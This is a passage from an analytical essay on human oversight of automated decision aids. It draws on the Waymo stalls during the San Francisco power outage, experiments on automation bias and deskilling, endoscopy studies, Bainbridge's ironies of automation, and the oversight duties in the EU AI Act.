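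The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo, but the requests came in a spike that created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As city officials urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended the service, directed its cars to park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

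The software could evidently recognise an unlit traffic light but, judging by the remedy, lacked enough information about the wider power cut. Waymo announced an update that gives cars this context so that they can cross more decisively. It also says that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the current size of its fleet. Although Waymo does not put it this way, this suggests that the software also overlooked how many other cars were requesting checks, which partly determines whether a car should request one.

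The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Waymo. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports the same statement, so it is not independent confirmation. Waymo's post does not give the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that stopped, and these cannot be inferred from the 7,000 crossings.

### When every case needs a person at once

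Keeping a person available for difficult cases works well if the cases arise separately, but an event such as a storm or power cut can make thousands difficult at once. A hypothetical fleet shows how abruptly the arrangement can fail.

Suppose 100 cars share four helpers, and each request takes a helper one minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs help in 1 per cent of minutes, independently of the others. The helpers then receive an average of one request a minute, and more than four in only about one minute in 300. During a power cut, each car needs help in 20 per cent of the minutes it spends driving. If all 100 cars are driving when the power fails, the helpers can answer only four of the 20 requests that arrive, on average, in the first minute.

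Cars that are waiting make no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. This happens when only 20 cars are still driving, because 20 per cent of 20 is four requests a minute. The other 80 cars are standing still, and each waits about 80 ÷ 4 = 20 minutes. The same calculation gives the effect of two possible remedies:

| During the power cut | Cars driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
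| Four helpers, 20% need help each minute | 20 | 80 | 20 minutes |
| Eight helpers, 20% need help each minute | 40 | 60 | 7.5 minutes |
| Four helpers, 5% need help each minute | 80 | 20 | 5 minutes |

An update that makes the cars request fewer checks, the kind Waymo chose, helps more here than doubling the staff. But it also gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Police officers were directing traffic by hand during the power cut, and a car that applies the four-way-stop rule at such a junction without requesting a check could do the wrong thing. Whether the update is worthwhile depends on how often the checks used to change a car's decision.

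The example also shows why suspending a service can be sensible. If the operator takes 80 of the 100 cars off the road, about 20 can still drive, the same number as before, and the rest no longer block the streets. Southwest did something similar when it cancelled two-thirds of its flights. It was worse off than the invented fleet because waiting created new work. Each crew without an assignment left later flights uncovered, which then needed attention too.

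Real requests may also depend on each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Helpers may have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

Diverted pilots could face the same bottleneck. If dozens of crews call Hanover at once to ask whether it has room, each may wait longer for an answer, which may be out of date by the time the crew arrives.

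### Are these automation failures?

In three of these cases (the alert setting, Southwest's software and Waymo's cars), the trouble could start without any component breaking. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study how people work with automation in nuclear power, think experiments have paid too little attention to such events. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that researchers have rarely explained what they mean by "automation failure", and that overly narrow or broad definitions make theories of human performance less useful. In support, they cite three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition.

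In the typical laboratory failure, an automated function suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer for no reason that the participant could discover. Skitka's flight task, in which the aid failed to announce six events out of 100, is similar. Participants could learn that the aid was imperfect, but not when to expect an error. At work, people can sometimes learn what causes failures. The crew of the Royal Majesty knew what the letters "DR" meant and had seen the GPS signal drop out before. Laboratory results could therefore underestimate experienced staff who know their system's weak points. They could also overestimate staff whose evidence is spread across several rooms and many hours, as it was on the ship.

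Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a wider classification, ranging from broken components to systems that work as designed but in situations they were not designed for. The Royal Majesty accident would be hard to put in a single class because a cable came loose, two manufacturers made incompatible assumptions, the display was easy to miss, and the owner had not bought formal training. The NTSB did not have to choose one factor, and included most of them in its findings.

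Several researchers replied, and the incidents suggest where each reply is useful. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that the main job of human factors research is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. It illustrates this with flight crews who did not receive that information. The argument fits the Royal Majesty well, since a prominent "no satellite position" message on the console might have prevented the accident. It fits Southwest less well, because the schedulers already knew they were behind. It would not help the Hamburg crew, whose aid has no traffic information to display.

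In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke places failures within a system of several people and machines. On the Royal Majesty, the lookouts saw the lights and the second officer heard their reports, but nobody told the master about the reports when he came to the bridge. An experiment with one participant and one screen could not reproduce that failure.

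Widening the system makes "automation failure" a less precise term, however. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as the system's boundaries expand, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions. If Southwest's "automation" includes its schedulers, telephone lines and winter planning, an automation failure is hard to distinguish from any other operational failure at the airline. Watterson can truthfully say that the automation kept working if the term covers only the software.

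van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification based on a well-known division of human performance into practised skills, the application of rules, and reasoning from knowledge. They describe Skraaning and Jamieson's categories as based on the visible symptoms of design problems, with the aim of improving training scenarios. Symptoms are a practical basis for training, because a crew meets the symptom before it knows the cause. But a silent failure has hardly any symptoms, so a trainer would have to build the scenario around small discrepancies, such as a buoy that does not appear.

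When researchers study overlooked factors, their choice of scenario matters more than their choice of definition. To test whether people detect an omission, they need a display that looks normal, as it did in the Hamburg experiment, rather than one that goes blank. To learn about overload, they would have to give a few people many difficult cases at once.

### Incidents that never become reports

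Reports of crews who missed a silent failure can't show how often crews miss one unless we also know how often others noticed the same kind of failure in time. If investigators had published 20 such reports, crews could have missed half of all cases, if others noticed the failure on 20 occasions, or 1 per cent, if others noticed it on 1,980.

The crew of the Royal Majesty had recognised earlier losses of the GPS signal and dealt with them, apparently without harm. These successes are on record only because the ship later ran aground and investigators asked about them. Similar successes on other ships would be missing from accident records because no accident followed. A confidential scheme for reporting near misses could collect some of them, but not the cases in which nobody noticed the problem and luck prevented an accident.

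Knowing the outcome also makes the clues look clearer than they were. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ship is badly off course on one night in 10,000, and that lookouts always report a strange light on such nights but also report one on 2 per cent of ordinary nights, for harmless reasons. A report then makes it 50 times as likely that the ship is off course, but the chance is still only about 1 in 200. An officer who ignores the report because he thinks the ship is on course will nearly always be right. He should check anyway, because reading the other receiver takes a minute and a grounding costs millions. The NTSB's criticism of the second officer is fair for that reason, especially since he had several clues.

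The same selection affects obvious failures, since the Senate did not summon airlines to explain storms in which their schedulers kept up. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked during smaller power cuts, but it gives no figures for how many there were or how close the helpers came to falling behind.

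## Whether people can still decide without the aid

Automation often takes away the easy cases people would have practised on and leaves them the hardest ones. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over if something went wrong. She wrote that designers who wanted to eliminate the unreliable human still left people the tasks the designers could not think how to automate.

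An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots the target and swings above and below it. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a novice. He also usually takes over when something is wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than average. He may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

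Choosing an airport takes little manual skill, but Bainbridge applied the argument to knowledge too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She reported a concern that operators at the time were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills.

A crew that learns that Hanover is full therefore needs four things to choose well without the aid:

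- **Skill:** they can compare airports without a ranking.
- **Current knowledge:** they know their fuel, their position and the state of the airports within reach.
- **Time:** they can finish the comparison before they have to turn.
- **Authority:** they may depart from the recommendation without being punished for it.

Having the authority to choose another option doesn't make up for a lack of workable options. For example, a captain may have every right to fly to a different airport but be unable to do so because the remaining fuel will reach only one.

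### Checking without taking in the answer

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied whether people detect a wrong recommendation and how well they perform once the aid is gone. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault set off the alarm, participants had to diagnose it, order the right repair and control the system by hand until the repair was complete. One group did everything unaided, and three groups had aids that took over different amounts of the work.

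| Version | What the aid did | Wrong diagnosis of the critical fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | Nothing | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | Named the fault | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and advice | Also listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and action | Also carried out the actions once the user agreed | 5 of 14 |

The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly before they misdiagnosed the critical one. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could fail and told them to check each diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 people with an aid still followed the wrong diagnosis. The difference between people with and without an aid has a two-sided p value of 0.02 (Fisher's exact test on the published counts). The three aids did not differ reliably.

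Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. People who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the people who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this by stopping the simulation right after the aid's last diagnosis, which was wrong, and asking participants what they had seen. Eleven had followed the diagnosis, five of them after a complete check. Four of those five could not correctly recall the readings, and three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been far below normal.

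An employer who audits oversight by logging which screens people open could therefore record a full check that caught nothing. Reminding these participants to open the readings would not have helped, so the remedy differs from the one for skipped checks. As in Skitka's flight task, they could find the contradicting facts on the screen, whereas the traffic at Hanover could not be found there.

### Working after the aid has gone

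In the first experiment, participants used their aids for two hours and then worked without them for 40 minutes. They all knew the aids were gone, so this part measured how well they could decide on their own, separately from how well they detected errors.

People diagnosed faults about as accurately as before they received the aid, and somewhat faster. The groups differed in how well they kept the oxygen level in range manually. Participants whose aids had left this work to them were considerably better at it than at the start, while those whose aid had done it for them were slightly worse (p < 0.05 for the difference in change).

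Manzey and colleagues infer that people kept their diagnostic knowledge even when an aid diagnosed for them. They may have kept it because they continued to check the aid's diagnoses. But two hours is a very short time to lose a skill, and the researchers acknowledge that the effects could be larger after months or years at work.

Researchers dispute whether such losses grow as an aid does more of the job. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

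The meta-analysis used rank correlations, where 1 means that performance always rose as the aid did more and −1 means that it always fell. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the aid had broken down completely. The second average came from nine studies, five of which suggested that performance fell as the aid did more. These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much.

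The harm seemed greatest when an aid went from analysing information to choosing the action, such as from a plain table of airports to a recommendation. Across that step, the average correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the studies that spanned this step had measured such performance, and both tested students on the same simulated life-support system. The harm may plausibly begin at this step, but two studies of one task are weak evidence for a general rule.

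In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes crews of licensed nuclear operators worse at handling failures, using a full simulator of a power plant. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation. The researchers concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

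Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in that study, a computerised system that guided crews through procedures, kept working when a valve in the plant failed. An aid that still works may well help people deal with a broken valve. They add that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing that it is open. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

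The objection about the valve is strong, but the nuclear study may be closer to the Hamburg case than the reply suggests. In both cases, the software kept working while something outside it went wrong. In Hamburg, however, the aid kept giving bad advice about the thing that had changed. Neither side has tested experts with an aid that does this, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect remains an open question for real work.

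### Endoscopists before and after AI

Medicine provides direct evidence on experienced professionals. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

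*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports figures from a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after, and included only procedures done without AI.

| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
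|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After AI was introduced | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop of 6 percentage points means that doctors detected adenomas in about one fewer patient for every 17 procedures. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true change could be small or very serious. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI had contributed to it.

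However, nobody randomly assigned the doctors or the periods, and the review lists other possible explanations, such as seasonal variation, a trend already under way and a change in the kinds of patients. Suppose that a doctor of constant skill finds adenomas in 35 per cent of older patients and 20 per cent of younger ones. The share of older patients would have to fall from 56 to 16 per cent to explain the whole drop, but a smaller shift could explain some of it. An analysis that adjusted for several variables still linked exposure to AI with lower detection, but it could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

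Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill (*The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Science Media Centre España, 2025). The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats colonoscopy data from Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that endoscopists learn from long-term use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied both learning and loss of skill in doctors with different levels of experience, using a prospective trial, which avoids some of the weaknesses of looking back through records.

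Even if AI did cause the Polish drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to a marker on the screen might search less actively without one, and three months seems a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. A lapse of attention might pass after a few unaided sessions, but a lost skill would need retraining.

### Knowledge takes time to build

Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. By the time they took over, they had in mind the predictions and decisions they had based on the raw readings, rather than the readings themselves. An operator who has been watching an automatic system lacks this understanding when he suddenly has to act, so he must decide on minimal information until he has had time to check and think.

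Her advice therefore depends on how fast a failure can develop. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If designers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. When the time available is between these extremes, people can "buy time" with responses they have rehearsed until they are nearly automatic.

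A diversion usually leaves the crew some minutes to think, and how many depends partly on when they discover the problem. Suppose they must turn within ten minutes and need six to check fuel, weather and capacity at three other airports. If a controller tells them at once that Hanover is full, they have four minutes to spare, but if they find out after five minutes, they are one minute short. The continuous hints in the Hamburg experiment were meant to let crews do some of this work during the quiet part of the flight.

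People can also run short of time when one event produces many difficult cases at once, as happened to those who answered requests from Waymo's cars. Even a skilled helper with full information about a car may get to it too late because other cars came first.

### Being allowed to disagree

Formal permission to override an aid can be weak in practice. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers were allowed to depart from the screening score, but some felt pressure not to. Bainbridge describes the opposite problem at an automated plant, where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual, which they were able but not permitted to do. She suggests that the operators valued their skill and did not want a job that was boring but carried a lot of responsibility.

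Managers have a reason to limit such freedom, because planners often made good sales forecasts worse. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argues that if a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than a person, asking that person to judge which of its decisions are acceptable is an impossible task.

Deciding without the aid is much easier when the aid has left something out. To rule out a full airport, a pilot needs only one fact from the controller and the right to act on it; she doesn't have to recalculate the scores of 20 airports. An employer could therefore give staff wide freedom to override the aid when they can name and check a fact it missed, but ask for more justification when they weigh the same facts differently.

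### Training with an aid that fails

Letting people experience a failure can work better than warning them about one. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, half of the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The difference is only just significant by the usual standard (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.049).

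Trust in the aid fell after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. People kept checking carefully even after their trust had recovered. In the two groups that worked with the aid for two hours, people who had seen it fail looked at 97 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for the others, without taking significantly longer.

The benefit of experiencing an aid's failures during training may not extend to other kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the same simulation with 23 participants. During training, one group encountered two faults that the aid failed to announce, while the other group was only told that failures might occur.

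| Later failure of the aid | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| First fault it did not announce | 18% overlooked it | 80% overlooked it |
| Second fault it did not announce | 18% overlooked it | 22% overlooked it |

The warned group caught up after experiencing a single real miss. Yet when the aid finally announced a fault and misdiagnosed it, 74 per cent of all participants followed the diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. Learning to watch for missing alarms had not taught people to question the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment found the reverse, with training on wrong diagnoses making people check diagnoses more carefully but not watch the system more closely between alarms.

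This result is a problem for training people to handle overlooked factors, because crews who have practised with a full airport may learn to ask about traffic and still not think of a strike by ground staff. Trainers could vary the missing factor between sessions so that crews might develop a habit of asking what else an event has changed. Bainbridge recommended something similar, arguing that training must teach general strategies because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The experiments with the life-support system do not show whether such a broad habit would transfer.

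### Keeping in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, giving them practice on a simulator. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

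In the life-support experiment, the aid that carried out the actions kept the oxygen level closest to its target while the aids were available. The level was out of range for an average of 103 seconds per fault with that aid, compared with 143 seconds with the aid that only diagnosed and 138 with the one that also gave advice. After the aids were removed, only the people who had done the work themselves had improved. An organisation that keeps staff in practice this way therefore has to accept worse results in routine cases, when the aid is available.

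When an aid is good, it is easy to underestimate how many extra errors staff will make without it. In the same experiment, people without an aid diagnosed about 91 per cent of faults correctly, and people with a working aid nearly all of them. Suppose staff at a similar plant handle 1,000 faults a year, the aid misdiagnoses about 1 per cent of them, and a manager has staff diagnose every tenth fault unaided. Staff would then misdiagnose about 9 of those 100 faults, compared with about 1 if they had followed the aid.

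1. The 100 unaided cases produce about nine wrong diagnoses.
2. Among the 900 aided cases, the aid is wrong about nine times.
3. If staff with no practice had followed all ten of the aid's errors, there would have been ten wrong diagnoses in the year.
4. The practice therefore has to enable staff to catch at least eight of the nine remaining errors just to break even.

Practising without the aid leads to extra mistakes, which is hard to justify if all mistakes are equally serious. It is more worthwhile if the aid's errors are much more harmful than ordinary ones, or if staff choose low-risk cases. A simulator avoids the extra mistakes but takes people away from their work.

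People also have to practice the right skill. Diagnosing a familiar fault unaided keeps that ability fresh, but a crew that practices ranking airports by the same criteria as the aid may get no better at considering traffic, which the aid overlooks.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

Designers can build some practice into every case by hiding the recommendation until the user has given an answer. In the blood-testing experiment, technologists with a critiquing system worked this way and made fewer errors than those without an aid. The life-support experiment suggests how much this could help. Thirteen of the 14 people who had to diagnose the critical fault themselves got it right, while 18 of the 42 who received the aid's diagnosis got it wrong. If people with an aid had to answer first, most would presumably start with the correct diagnosis, although some might abandon it when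 the aid disagreed.

Forming an answer before seeing the recommendation also helps with the four requirements, because the person exercises the skill every time and has already looked at the current facts. But this takes time, which can cancel the benefit of the aid. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

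Asking people for their own answer before showing the recommendation would make sense when decisions are rare, serious and not too urgent, as many diversions are. If people make hundreds of routine decisions a day, they might soon enter the first plausible answer just to see the recommendation. Like a critic, this method cannot reveal a factor that neither the person nor the aid has considered.

### What the rules require

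Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

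These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

The Act would do little for the Hamburg crew directly. It leaves most aviation products to aviation law, and lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write that law. A hand-tuned weighted sum might not even count as AI under the Act.

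In its non-binding *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises applicants to assess whether a system could cause its users to lose skills, and to counter that risk with training. It also advises them to have the system monitor whether its inputs stay within the range it was designed for, and inform users when they do not. The training advice goes beyond giving users a right to override the system, but the monitoring would not detect that an airport is full.

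A duty to allow overrides, taken by itself, meets only part of one requirement:

| Requirement | What a right to override gives the person | What the person may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | A reason for the employer to provide training | Recent practice at the whole task |
| Current knowledge | Nothing directly | Someone to ask about facts the aid does not hold |
| Time | Nothing directly | Enough staff, or an early enough warning, to work out an alternative |
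| Authority | Formal permission | Protection from targets and reviews that penalise overrides |

Articles 14 and 26 go beyond that minimum by covering understanding, competence and training as well as authority. Neither mentions time. An employer might read "support" as including time, but could also appoint a trained and authorised overseer with 30 seconds for each case.

An inspector could test whether oversight works by running a drill instead of looking for an override button. In a simulator, the aid would recommend an airport, a controller would then declare it full, and the inspector would record whether the crew find a sound alternative in time. Repeating the drill without the controller's message would show how many crews think to ask whether the airport has room.
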